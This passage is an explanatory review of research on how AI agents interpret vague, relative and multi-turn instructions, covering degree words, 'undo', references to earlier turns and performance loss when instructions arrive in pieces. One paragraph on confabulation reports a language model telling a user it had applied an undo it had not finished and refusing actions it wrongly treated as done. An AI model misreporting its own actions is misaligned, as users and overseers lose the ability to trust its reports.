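Choosing by measured steps cut the error by almost half compared with the fixed rule. The fixed rule's degree words were plausible choices, but for Qwen they were no better than leaving the size out, and for Gemma they were worse.

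Nearly all the gain came from the 24-unit changes, where the program often replaced "much" with "somewhat". At 12 units both methods chose "somewhat", so the results were identical, and at 6 units the average gain was less than one unit. The median difference over all cases was zero. Gemma finished within 5 units of the target 1,398 times with measured steps and 1,400 times with the fixed rule. So using measured steps prevents large mistakes but doesn't make ordinary adjustments more precise. Even at 24 units, Qwen's mean error was still about 15, because no phrase had a typical step near the right size.

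A smaller test with Qwen allowed up to five corrections in a row. When corrections named only the direction, 148 of 200 colours came within 5 units of the target, and there were 174 reversals of direction. Adding a degree word chosen using measured step sizes raised the number of colours to 192 and reduced reversals to 48.

The program in these tests knew both the target and the model's usual steps, while a real user knows the target but has to learn the steps by watching. It seems more useful for the agent to learn from the user instead, using the changes that a particular user accepts or corrects to work out how much they mean by "a bit", but neither study tried this. Both also used small models, so the spacing they found may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

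### Giving a number or looking first

If the user knows the amount, it is safest to state it. The exact instructions in *ColorRef* also told the model to leave the other two axes alone, which gave them an unfair advantage, but their errors of 0.35 and 0.08 are so far below the rest that this can hardly explain the difference. Even with exact numbers, Qwen missed the stated value by more than one unit 39 times in about 2,100 attempts, and once by 51.

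A user who can't give a number should look at each result before giving the next instruction. "Left a bit, slightly bigger and much darker" makes the agent guess three amounts before the user sees any result. If the user gives the instructions one at a time, the first "slightly" shows how much this agent changes something when told "slightly", at least for that object and starting point. Later uses of "slightly" may produce different amounts, as they did in Tabach's experiment when the starting share rose.

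The agent can state the number it chose, as in "moved 20 pixels left". This takes only a few words and gives the user a unit to work with. A user who couldn't have said in advance how far the logo should move can then reply "make it 50".

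## What "it", "the previous one" and "undo" refer to

In "make it 50", "it" means the distance the logo has just moved. An agent that took "it" to mean the logo might set the logo's width to 50 pixels. The slide shows where the logo is but not how far it moved, so the agent needs a record of its last action. Other short instructions require different records.

| Instruction | What the agent has to look up |
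|---|---|
| "Make it bold" | The object the conversation was last about |
| "Delete", with nothing named | What the user has selected or last mentioned |
| "Delete the third row" | The rows as they stand now, or as they stood when the user last looked |
| "Do the same to the title" | The last action |
| "Put it back" | What the agent removed, and where it was |
| "Use the plan from before we moved the workshop" | Earlier versions, and the change that separates them |
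| "A little more" | The setting that the last action changed |
| "Undo that" | Past actions, and what each one replaced |

A row number can refer to a different row once an earlier instruction has changed the table. Suppose a table lists Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, and the user types "delete the second row" and then "delete the third row". An agent that counts rows in the current table deletes Ben and then Dan, but a user reading from a printout of the original table meant Cara, not Dan. If the user had typed "delete the second and third rows" as one instruction, both numbers would clearly refer to the original table, but an agent that deleted one row at a time from the top down would still delete Dan by mistake. It can avoid this by looking up both names before it deletes anything.

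"Do the same" raises a different problem, because it can mean repeating an operation or repeating its result. Suppose the agent has made a 200-pixel logo 20% smaller, and the user says "do the same to the title", which is 800 pixels wide. Repeating the operation makes the title 640 pixels wide, while repeating the result makes it 160. If the agent turned "20% smaller" into "set the width to 160 pixels" so that it could safely retry the call, it also has to keep the user's original wording, because a log with only the converted instruction would support the wrong reading.

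### The SCONE datasets

Some early systems could interpret references to previous requests, and others to the current state of the world. Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections*, studied instructions that need both. They built three miniature worlds, which later researchers call SCONE. ALCHEMY involves pouring, draining and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. In SCENE, people in coloured shirts and hats move around a stage and trade hats. TANGRAMS has a row of shapes that closes up when one is removed. A program generated chains of five changes, and online workers described each change. This produced nearly 14,000 sequences, with instructions such as "mix", "he moves back", "repeat step 3" and "bring it back".

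The workers needed some encouragement to write this way, because "beaker 2" is clearer than "it" and not much longer. The researchers therefore made the program favour recently used objects and removed the position markers from the stage. This makes SCONE a good collection of context-dependent instructions but a poor guide to how common they are.

Let w₀ be the starting state and z₁, z₂ and so on the actions that a system has inferred. To interpret instruction i, the system uses the context

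cᵢ = (w₀, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁)

and carrying out zᵢ in that context gives the next state, wᵢ. Two kinds of pointer reach into the record. The pointer actions[i] retrieves the type of action in step i, and args[i][j] retrieves the jth thing that the action applied to. After "pour the last green beaker into beaker 2", for example, the instruction "then into the first beaker" has no verb and doesn't mention what to pour. The system fills the gaps with actions[1], which is pouring, and args[1][2], which is beaker 2.

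An agent can reconstruct every later state from the starting state and a full list of actions if each action always has the same effect and nobody else changes the work. Agents often can't rely on either condition, so they also need to save copies of past states.

The 2016 systems did badly on longer sequences. In TANGRAMS, the better of the two systems reached the right state in 64.9% of cases after three instructions and 27.6% after five. If all instructions were equally hard and errors were independent, the figure after five would be about 49% (0.649 to the power 5/3). Long and colleagues note that later instructions tend to depend more on context. Their systems had also trained only on sequences of one or two instructions, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

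Suhr and Artzi (2018), in *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation*, measured how far back such references go. In 90 SCONE sequences, they found 160 references to something from an earlier instruction. For 106 of these, the last explicit mention was one instruction back, and for 17 it was three or four back.

They then trained a neural network that saw the earlier instructions and the current state. When they removed the earlier instructions, accuracy on full sequences fell from 60.3% to 27.6% in TANGRAMS, but only from 71.8% to 66.1% in ALCHEMY. "Undo" is meaningless without a history, but a description such as "the red beaker" can often be understood from the current state alone.

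Even the complete network had no record of the states before earlier instructions. If a user says "remove the third figure" and then "put it back in the same place", neither the words nor the current row shows which figure it was. Such references accounted for 13 of the 50 TANGRAMS errors that Suhr and Artzi examined.

### "The heated one"

An agent can have the right record and still fail to use it. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tested language models that plan household tasks for a simulated robot, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Each instruction followed a conversation that gave its context. In the hardest version, only the first mention of an object used its name, and later mentions used phrases such as "it" or "the heated one". One planner understood "potato" but took "the heated one" to mean a plate.

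| Model | Later mentions | Wrong or missing object | Right object, failed plan | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Named | 7.1% | 47.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not named | 46.2% | 29.5% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Named | 22.6% | 30.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not named | 53.9% | 24.0% | 77.9% |

All the planners' success rates fell, by between 7.4 and 36.9 percentage points, when instructions no longer named the objects. The models could often work out which object was meant when prompted to think about it, so Jiang and colleagues had the model rewrite the instruction clearly before planning. This cut Llama's failure rate on these instructions from 77.9% to 70.7%.

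Rewriting also cut failures from 53.1% to 41.0% on instructions that already used names, which suggests that resolving references was only part of the benefit. Removing the conversation reduced failures on those instructions almost as much, to 42.3%, so rewriting probably helped there by keeping a distracting conversation out of the planner's input. But when instructions used references like "the heated one", removing the conversation raised failures to 90.6%. Most of these models were small ones from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may handle such references much better.

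### "A little more"

"A little more" doesn't specify which setting to change or by how much. It is usually read as continuing the last change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built this reading into BRIDGE, a system that lets people adjust a robot by voice while it feeds, washes or scratches them. After "go faster", its model, GPT-4.1, interprets "a little bit more" as another, smaller increase in speed. "Go faster" doubles the speed by default, so if "a little bit more" multiplies it by 1.2, the robot moves at 2.4 times its original speed. If the user had said "go faster and press harder", "a little more" could apply to the speed, the force or both.

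BRIDGE keeps only the latest exchange in its conversation history, which is enough to handle one "undo that". If the user said it again, the only exchange on record would be the first undo, so the robot might restore the change it had just removed when the user wanted to go back another step.

Reversing a change can also fail to restore the original value. Wang and colleagues capped the robot's speed at 0.1 metres per second. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.08 and the user says "go faster". Doubling would give 0.16, but the cap holds it to 0.1. If the robot then undoes the change by halving its speed, it ends up at 0.05. To return to 0.08, it needs to have stored the old speed.

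Sometimes the user refers to a change that never happened. The researchers tested BRIDGE with 18 people aged 74 to 90, and in one condition the robot paused after each command and then carried on as before. During arm washing, participants still tended to report success, and some said they had felt the force change. If one of them had said "undo that", the log would have contained no change to undo.

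### Earlier versions

People who revise a document with a model often want to return to a version from several turns ago, but they rarely refer to it by number. *MultiChallenge*, a test of long conversations from January 2025, includes the phrase "the plan we had before we adjusted the workshop's ending time". To follow it, the model has to find the turn that changed the ending time, retrieve the plan from just before it, copy that plan accurately and make the new edit.

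Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, had people grade six models on 41 such conversations.

| Model | Passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 39.02% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 24.39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.51% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 17.07% |
| Mistral Large | 7.32% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.88% |

These scores understate the six models' ability because the researchers kept a conversation only if at least three of the six failed it. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model that played no part in the selection, scored 36.59% under automatic grading, more than five of the six. It's hard to believe it was really better at tracking versions than a model over a hundred times its size.

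Scores have risen since then. In a 2026 update with a refined dataset, Scale Labs reported overall results of 65.67% for Gemini 3 Pro, 63.41% for GPT-5.1 and 63.19% for GPT-5, the last two with extended thinking. Those figures cover all four skills in the test, of which versioned editing had the lowest scores. The models date from 2025, so the results don't cover the leading models of December 2026.

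Retrieving the right version may not be enough either. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) points out that a revised text can contain the new content and still describe what it replaced. A programme for guests might say "the workshop now ends at 4 pm instead of 5 pm", although the guests never saw the earlier time. A test that checked only for the new time would mark this correct.

### What "undo" undoes

Suppose a user tells a slide agent to "shrink the logo and move it left", and then to "make the title red and bold". The agent makes four changes, in that order. The user clicks on the logo and types "undo that".

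| Reading of "that" | Result |
|---|---|
| The last action | The title is no longer bold but stays red |
| The last instruction | The title is neither red nor bold |
| The last change to the selected object | The logo moves back but stays small |

An ordinary undo button usually reverses one step at a time, and the user can press it again. An agent's user sees instructions and results rather than tool calls, so a bare "undo that" is usually better read as referring to the last instruction. Here, the click on the logo is a good reason to choose a different reading. To support all three readings, the agent has to record which instruction each action belonged to and which object it changed.

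Undoing an older change is harder, because later work may depend on it. Suppose a logo is 200 pixels wide, the user makes it 20% smaller and then 30 pixels wider, and the agent ends at 190. The user now wants to undo the shrinking. The agent could do any of these:

- It could restore the state before the shrinking, which gives 200 pixels and loses the later change.
- It could apply the opposite change to the current width, which gives 190 ÷ 0.8 = 237.5 pixels.
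- It could start from 200 and repeat everything except the shrinking, which gives 230 pixels.

Repeating the remaining steps best fits a request to undo one change and keep the rest. It fails if a later step depends on the undone one, such as recolouring a border that no longer exists.

Some actions can't be reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) separates exact restoration from compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. An apology for an email sent by mistake would be compensation, because the recipient may already have read the email. According to the paper, an undo command alone doesn't justify letting an agent act without permission. The agent also needs the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested way to do so and protection for later work.

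The agent's log can also be wrong. *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026) describes a language model that reported to a participant editing a virtual scene that it had applied an undo when it hadn't finished. In 28 other cases in the study, the model wrongly treated an action as already completed and refused to do it. A log of attempted actions is therefore a poor basis for the next "undo", and the agent should check each result before recording it.

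### Undo and redo in video editing

*VideoBanana* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) introduces ChatVE-Bench, the most detailed test of undo so far. The benchmark has 144 video-editing sessions of five to eight turns each. Of the 907 turns, 37.8% revise, undo or redo an earlier edit. For example, a user might turn a hoodie yellow, change several other things and then ask for the original black back.

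The benchmark defines "undo" exactly. An edit sets a property of an object to a value, and Aₜ is the set of edits still active after turn t. The expected video is the original with every edit in Aₜ applied. Undoing an edit removes it from the set, along with any edits that build on it, and redoing it puts it back. The expected result never depends on what the system produced earlier, so a mistake at turn 2 still counts against the system at turn 6 if the edit is still active. The checklist for each turn covers all the edits so far, including whether the undone ones are gone.

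The researchers tested three video editors in the usual way, by giving each one the user's latest message and its own latest video. They then built VideoBanana, an agent that controls one of these editors, CoinVE-Edit. After each message, a language model updates a list of everything the user currently wants. The agent also saves every video it produces, with a record of which edits a second model could see in it. To undo an edit, the agent goes back to a saved video without that edit and redoes any later work missing from it.

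| Editing accuracy (out of 100) | Three editors, message by message | VideoBanana |
|---|---|---|
| All edits, at the final turn | 35.3 to 63.8 | 85.3 |
| Revisions | 23.8 to 62.0 | 81.6 |
| Undo | 40.8 to 49.8 | 92.7 |
| Redo, where the undo had worked | 10.9 to 26.5 | 80.8 |

The last row leaves out redos that followed a failed undo, because an editor that never removed a necklace will seem to have restored it perfectly when the user asks for it back.

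CoinVE-Edit alone scored 50.6 at the final turn, so VideoBanana's gain of almost 35 points came from how it used the editor. However, the plain editors had no access to the conversation, so when told to undo an earlier change, they had no information about what had been there before. The comparison shows how much a record of earlier turns helps, but it doesn't show that the editors would misread "undo" if they had one.

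A separate test better shows what the list of current wishes contributes. The researchers applied all the user's messages to the original video once, and only the list once, then checked 95 details that the user had undone or replaced. With all the messages, 56% of these details came out as the user wanted, compared with 97% with only the list.

VideoBanana used Gemini models, and a Gemini model also graded the results, so the grading could have favoured it. But it still scored 84.2 when the researchers switched the agent to Qwen3.8-27B. A more important limit is that every edit in ChatVE-Bench is absolute, such as "the jacket is blue". The researchers left relative commands like "a little brighter" for later work, so the benchmark doesn't test undoing one relative change from the middle of a series.

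### Whose left?

Directions can depend on where the user is. If a user sits facing a robot, the user's left is the robot's right. Suppose a cup is 10 centimetres too far to the user's right. If the robot uses its own left, "10 centimetres left" puts the cup 20 centimetres out, and "20 centimetres left" then puts it 40 centimetres out. In the earlier formula for repeated corrections, this is k = −1, and the error doubles each time. A user can also reverse the meaning of "left" mid-task, without saying so, by walking to the other side of the table.

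In *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat viewpoint as one of four sources of ambiguity in instructions to robots. The others are several matching objects ("the cup" in a room with three), vague descriptions ("the large chair") and vague actions ("deal with the cup"). They collected 22,081 instructions for 703 indoor scenes. Human annotators judged 11,601 of the instructions ambiguous, including 1,750 because of viewpoint or similar spatial terms.

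Models then had to say whether each instruction was ambiguous. LLaVA-Video identified 88% of the spatial cases as ambiguous but only 21% of the clear instructions as clear, so it labelled most instructions of both kinds ambiguous. Robin3D labelled most of them clear, identifying only 5% of the spatial cases but 94% of the clear instructions. The researchers' own system, AmbiVer, gives a model a map of the room from above and close-up views of the objects that the instruction might mean. It identified 78% of the spatial cases and 68% of the clear instructions, so a robot that asked whenever AmbiVer reported an ambiguity would query about a third of its clear instructions.

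Those figures may overstate the models' ability, because the dataset includes only instructions on which all three annotators agreed. The models were also small, and none had to work out from whose perspective the user meant "left".

### People act first and check afterwards

People facing the same ambiguities seldom ask about them. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a Minecraft building game. One player, the architect, can see the target structure and gives instructions to the other, the builder, who places the blocks.

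In one conversation, the architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed which block that was, and the architect replied, "not the one you just placed". The builder corrected the work and asked, "like that?" In another, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side". The builder carried on and later had to revise the work extensively. When the researchers gave the same conversations to language models, one asked which of two places the architect meant by "the previous one", and one asked whether "the same thing" meant a mirror image.

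There were 16 ambiguous references to things in the scene. The human builders asked no relevant questions about them at the time, while Llama 3.3 70B asked five and Llama 2 13B asked none without extra prompting to reason. The models' instructions required them to include a question if anything might be unclear, so these counts don't show how often they would ask without that requirement.

Guessing was usually sensible for the builders, because many of the ambiguous expressions were remarks such as "that's perfect", where it hardly matters what "that" covers, and a misplaced block is easy to remove. The builders also tended to act and then ask "like this?" or "is this right?", which Madge and colleagues never saw the models do. A builder who asks right after guessing what "the previous one" means has only a few blocks to move if the guess is wrong. Correcting the same guess takes much more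 work once the builder has copied the structure to the other side.

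## Early guesses that later instructions do not correct

A language model's context includes its own earlier replies, which usually do not mark what the user agreed to and what the model guessed. A guess in the first reply therefore becomes part of the evidence the model uses to interpret the next instruction.

Laban and colleagues illustrate this with a maths problem. A user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers now will probably say three hours, which assumes that none melt. The user then mentions that two melt every 15 minutes. That is eight an hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. But a model that starts from its earlier answer might reason that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay can replace them in another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. That ignores the snowballs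 that melt during the extra time. The model has used the new fact to adjust its first answer instead of solving the problem again.

### One instruction in several pieces

Laban and colleagues first published their experiments in May 2025 and presented them at the ICLR conference in 2026. They took instructions that models usually handle well and had a language model split each one into reworded pieces, or "shards". The first shard gave the goal and each later one added a detail. The later shards had to make sense in any order. To check that nothing was lost, the researchers gave a model all the shards at once, both in order and shuffled, and dropped any instruction whose shards scored below 80% of the original's score. They edited the rest by hand, which left 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks.

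They compared five ways of delivering an instruction.

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
| Concat | All the pieces in one message, as a list |
| Sharded | At most one new piece per message |
| Recap | The same as sharded, then a last message repeating every piece |
| Snowball | One new piece per message, along with all the earlier ones |

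GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, such as one that answered the tested model's question. It also sorted the tested model's replies into seven kinds, including clarification questions and attempted answers. A program scored every attempt, and the conversation ended when one was correct or the pieces ran out. The researchers didn't warn the tested model that details would arrive gradually.

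The main experiment covered 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It included ten runs per instruction in each of the first three conditions and produced more than 200,000 conversations. GPT-4.1's scores (out of 100) are fairly typical.

| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database: write a query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
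| Actions: call software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths: solve a word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Data-to-text: caption a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary: summarise documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. Laban and colleagues describe this as a fall in average performance from 90% to 65%. These figures are loose, because even the best model averaged only 78 across the six tasks with full instructions. The average relative loss of 39% is a better summary. When models received all the pieces together in one message, they kept 95% of their full-instruction score, so the rewording needed to split the instruction explains very little of the loss.

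GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini performed worse even when an instruction was split into only two parts. But neither model's performance dropped on a seventh task, translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, because each new sentence left the earlier translations correct. By the same logic, an agent should handle a series of separate edits more reliably than messages that keep changing what one piece of work requires.

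### Aptitude and unreliability

Suppose a model attempts the same instruction N times and gets the scores S₁ to S_N. Laban and colleagues define three measures:

- Average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) ÷ N
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Both are calculated for each instruction and then averaged.

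A model whose success rate on ten instructions falls to 60% might solve six of them every time and the other four never, which gives A = 60 and U = 0. Or it might solve nine of them six or seven times in ten and the last one never, which gives A = 90 and U = 90. The results were closer to the second case. When instructions were sharded rather than given in full, aptitude fell by about 15% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude fell from 83 to 71 and its unreliability rose from 13 to 50.

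These measures are crude for tasks that are simply right or wrong. A model that succeeds in two runs out of ten and a model that succeeds in eight both get A = 100 and U = 100. So the results show that models could still do most of the tasks some of the time, but not how often, and they don't establish that randomness is the root of the problem. With the randomness setting at zero for both the model and the simulated user, unreliability was still about 30 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3 and 7 when they had full instructions. A tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

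### Four causes

Laban and colleagues identified four causes in the logs, starting with premature answers. On the code and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because a correct answer ended the conversation. If they measured timing as a share of the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt would always count as late.

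Models also built on their old attempts when they should have replaced them. Answers grew with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to full instructions. Even the correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests they contained code left over from abandoned guesses.

The third cause is uneven attention to the user's messages. In the summary task, where each turn added new documents, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to the newest documents and 8% were to those from the second turn.

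The fourth is long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. On five of the six tasks, models did better in the runs where they wrote less. On code, the runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3 and those with the longest averaged 42.5. The comparison was between runs of the same model on the same instruction, so harder problems can't explain the difference. But failed conversations last longer, and answers get longer as a conversation goes on, so failure may cause some of the length. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the others and got lost just as badly.

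### Repeating the request, or deleting the replies

Repeating the details should fix the problem if the model had merely lost track of them. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

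The recap recovered about half of the loss (44% for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o). Repeating everything at each turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively, but it is more practical because an agent can't know which message will be the user's last. Telling GPT-4o, in one sentence of its standing instructions, that the user might leave things out and that it could ask questions raised its sharded average by only about one point.

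The recap is more useful as evidence about the cause. Its last message contains every requirement, just as the concat message does. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of sharded conversations, and the recap fixed 43% of those failures (17.5 points). Starting fresh with the concat message should have fixed at least 78% of them, because GPT-4o failed only 9.1% of the time in that condition, even if all those failures fell on problems it had also failed in the sharded condition. The old conversation was therefore still hurting performance after the user had restated everything.

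*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by having Qwen2.5-7B write the final answer to sharded conversations twice, once with its earlier replies in place and once with only the user's messages.

| Task | Replies kept | Replies deleted | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 16.8% | 54.5% | 82.2% |
| Database | 38.2% | 43.2% | 61.2% |
| Maths | 60.2% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
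| Code | 74.4% | 79.9% | 84.8% |

The user's words were identical in the first two columns, so the difference must come from the model's own replies. Deleting those replies closed more than half of the gap on actions and maths, but only about a fifth on database queries. The gain on code was too small to rule out chance. Early guesses are therefore a large part of this model's problem, but not all of it.

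### Contextual inertia

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "contextual inertia" to mean a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning when new information has made that reasoning wrong. They had GPT-4o rate how closely a model's final answer followed its previous reply. The ratings were similarly high whether the final answer was right or wrong, so the models relied on bad replies as heavily as good ones.

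GPT-4o also sorted the failures by cause and traced 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies. The rest were new mistakes in the last turn. That range overstates the share among all failures, because the researchers only included problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information at once. This filter removes many problems on which a model would make new mistakes anyway. The models were also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

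Explicit corrections didn't always work. In one test, the user gave a complete problem with wrong numbers and then corrected them one by one. Qwen2.5-7B got 67% of the final answers right.

Agents can show the same inertia in their actions. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents started from the same position in a maze but with different records of earlier moves. Agents with a record of bad moves explored badly. The paper's explanation is that models learn from examples in their context, which is normally a strength, and treat their own past actions as examples to copy. If so, an agent that has interpreted "left a bit" as 40 pixels may copy that interpretation later.

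### Is the fault in the model or in the mismatch?

Liu and colleagues dispute this diagnosis. They defend early answers and blame the mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. The simulated user in these experiments rarely objects to a wrong assumption and just adds the next detail. A user who thinks the model has forgotten the melting may type the same words as one who is satisfied and adding a detail, and the model tends to take those words as approval.

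Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that sits between the user and the assistant. It works like this:

1. For five problems from each task, the researchers pair a failed sharded conversation with the full instruction that succeeded.
2. Another model, the refiner, compares the pairs and writes a short set of rules for interpreting users.
3. During a new conversation, the mediator applies the rules to the transcript and rewrites it as one explicit request.
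4. The assistant answers that request and doesn't see the conversation.

They tested this in February 2026 on code, database, actions and maths.

| Model | Full | Sharded | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper reports 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. The mediator recovered around 60% of the loss for each model. On GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation scored only 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, scored 56.5. These two scores are good evidence against forgetting as the main cause.

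The theory is less convincing than the mediator. It claims that neither scale nor training alone can close the gap, which depends on information being absent from the conversation. In these experiments, the user has given all the information by the last turn. The concat scores show this, since models do nearly as well with the pieces in one message as with the original instruction.

The mediator's own success points the same way. Let I be the user's intention, C the conversation, E the rules and Û the rewritten request. Rewriting can't create information about the intention, so the uncertainty that remains after reading Û is at least as great as the uncertainty after reading C and E:

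H(I | Û) ≥ H(I | C, E)

In the example that Liu and colleagues publish, the rules have the mediator collect the facts that the user provided, ignore the assistant's replies and put everything in a sensible order. These are general instructions for reading a conversation, and they work because C already contained the answer. E could supply what C lacks if the rules instead described a particular user's habits.

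Liu and colleagues also report that models of very different sizes keep about 60% of their full score, with a range of 50% to 66%, which they take as a sign that all models share the same picture of the average user. The share varied more between tasks. For example, GPT-4.1 kept 77% of its score in maths and 49% on database queries. A shared tendency to stick to early answers would fit these figures equally well.

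Two groups have since reduced the loss by training alone. Zheng and colleagues trained models to reply as they would if their own earlier replies weren't in the conversation. At the final turn, the training target also included a clean restatement of the whole task. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's sharded average from 52.8 to 66.1, or from 66.5% to 84.1% of its full score, and Llama 3.1 8B improved by a similar amount. Chen and colleagues rewarded correct final answers, and gave extra reward to answers the original model would have found likely given the whole problem. Qwen2.5-7B's maths score rose from 64% to 86%. The model was trained only on maths, and its code score rose much less, from 31% to 35%.

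Both groups trained small models on conversations split in the same way as the test, so the models may partly have learned the format. Still, the results contradict the claim that training can't help here. The claim does hold when information really is missing, in which case the agent has to ask the user or already know them.

### Drift that levels off

If each guess made the next one worse, the gap should keep growing, but the distance from GPT-4.1's predictions that Dongre and colleagues measured in October 2025 levelled off. They describe the change in this distance, D, from one turn to the next as a straight line plus noise:

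change in D = a + b × D + noise

If b is negative, the distance D tends to shrink when it is large and grow when it is small, so it hovers around −a ÷ b. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a force that pulls the model back towards the goal.

The fitted slopes don't establish such a force. If D were pure noise around a fixed average, with no connection between turns, an unusually high value would normally be followed by a lower one, and the slope would be −1. Without reminders, the slopes ran from −0.96 to −1.43, which is about what noise would produce. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44. Taken literally, that means each deviation is multiplied by 1 − 2.44 = −1.44 at the next turn, so D would swing more widely each turn. The slope is probably imprecise, since it was fitted to only eight turns.

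The modest effect of reminders is easier to believe. In simulated customer-service conversations, restating the goal cut the average distance by 6% to 12%, and a model judge rated the replies as better aligned with the goal. In a rewriting task, the fitted level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

A model can also get lost even if the gap levels off. If it settles on the wrong plan for the snowballs and never revisits it, the gap stays the same size and the answer is still wrong at turn ten.

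### How large is the loss for real users?

Laban and colleagues think their simulations underestimate the problem. The simulated user states the goal in the first message, never contradicts itself and eventually supplies every detail, which real users often don't. The scoring is also generous, because a conversation counts as a success if any attempt was right, even though a person who has seen four different answers may not know which to trust.

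There is also reason to suspect the opposite, because a real user who reads "three hours" can reply "that's too short, you've forgotten the melting", and the simulated user seldom made such corrections. Someone watching an agent edit a slide can often see a wrong guess at once, so the experiments apply best to tasks where mistakes are hard to see, such as writing a database query or a long program. Errors by the simulator itself matter less, since they put the model at a disadvantage less than 2% of the time in the conversations that the researchers checked by hand.

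The size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on split instructions from the same sources and got much higher scores.

| Task | Laban and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 51.6% | 74.7% |
| Database | 35.4% | 77.0% |
| Actions | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Maths | 61.5% | 83.5% |

The samples weren't identical, and Singh and colleagues added a model as judge where automatic matching had proved inadequate, as in maths. An agent's performance loss in ordinary use may therefore differ from 39%.

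The problem outlasted the models of early 2025. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 kept only about half of its full score, no better than GPT-4o-mini. None of these studies covers the leading models of December 2026, some of which may have been trained to avoid this failure.

### Shortening the history without losing what it refers to

If old replies do harm, an agent could work from a shorter history. In Singh and colleagues' system, a second model condenses each block of four exchanges in the background, guided by worked examples of what to keep. A simple rule skips this step when the conversation is too dense to shorten safely. The system cut the stored history by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations. Accuracy on the four tasks above rose by one to six points with Llama 3.3 70B, but the change across all ten datasets was not statistically significant. The average gain for GPT-5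 was 3.3%. When the researchers replaced the worked examples with a plain request for a summary, scores fell, and the summaries often left out important user instructions.

Discarding an assistant's replies is safer in these benchmarks than it would be for most agents. Laban and colleagues wrote the later pieces to make sense in any order, so none of them refers to something the assistant said or did. A user's instructions to an agent often do. For example, a user might say "Make it 50" after the agent reports that it moved a logo 20 pixels, and a mediator that ignored the agent's replies could not determine what to set to 50.

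An agent could instead keep the user's own words and an accurate log of its actions, but discard the reasoning behind those actions. The log would record that the agent had taken another 20% off the logo, but the agent would not treat its guess that "the user thinks in percentages" as established. The video-editing agent VideoBanana works in roughly this way, but it was tested only on absolute edits, so it never had to work out the baseline for a relative instruction such as "a little more".

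## When the user revises a request or changes task

In the experiments with split instructions, each new message added a detail to a request that never changed. Real users also take back instructions, make exceptions and move on to other tasks, so the agent has to work out which earlier instructions still apply.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a hotel in Lisbon for 3 to 5 May, under €150 a night and near the conference centre. The agent lists some hotels, and the user replies, "What about Porto?"

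| What the reply does | What the user wants | What happens to the old details |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the request | Hotels in both cities, to compare | Lisbon, the dates and the price limit stay |
| Replaces a part | A hotel in Porto instead | Lisbon goes, and the dates and price limit stay |
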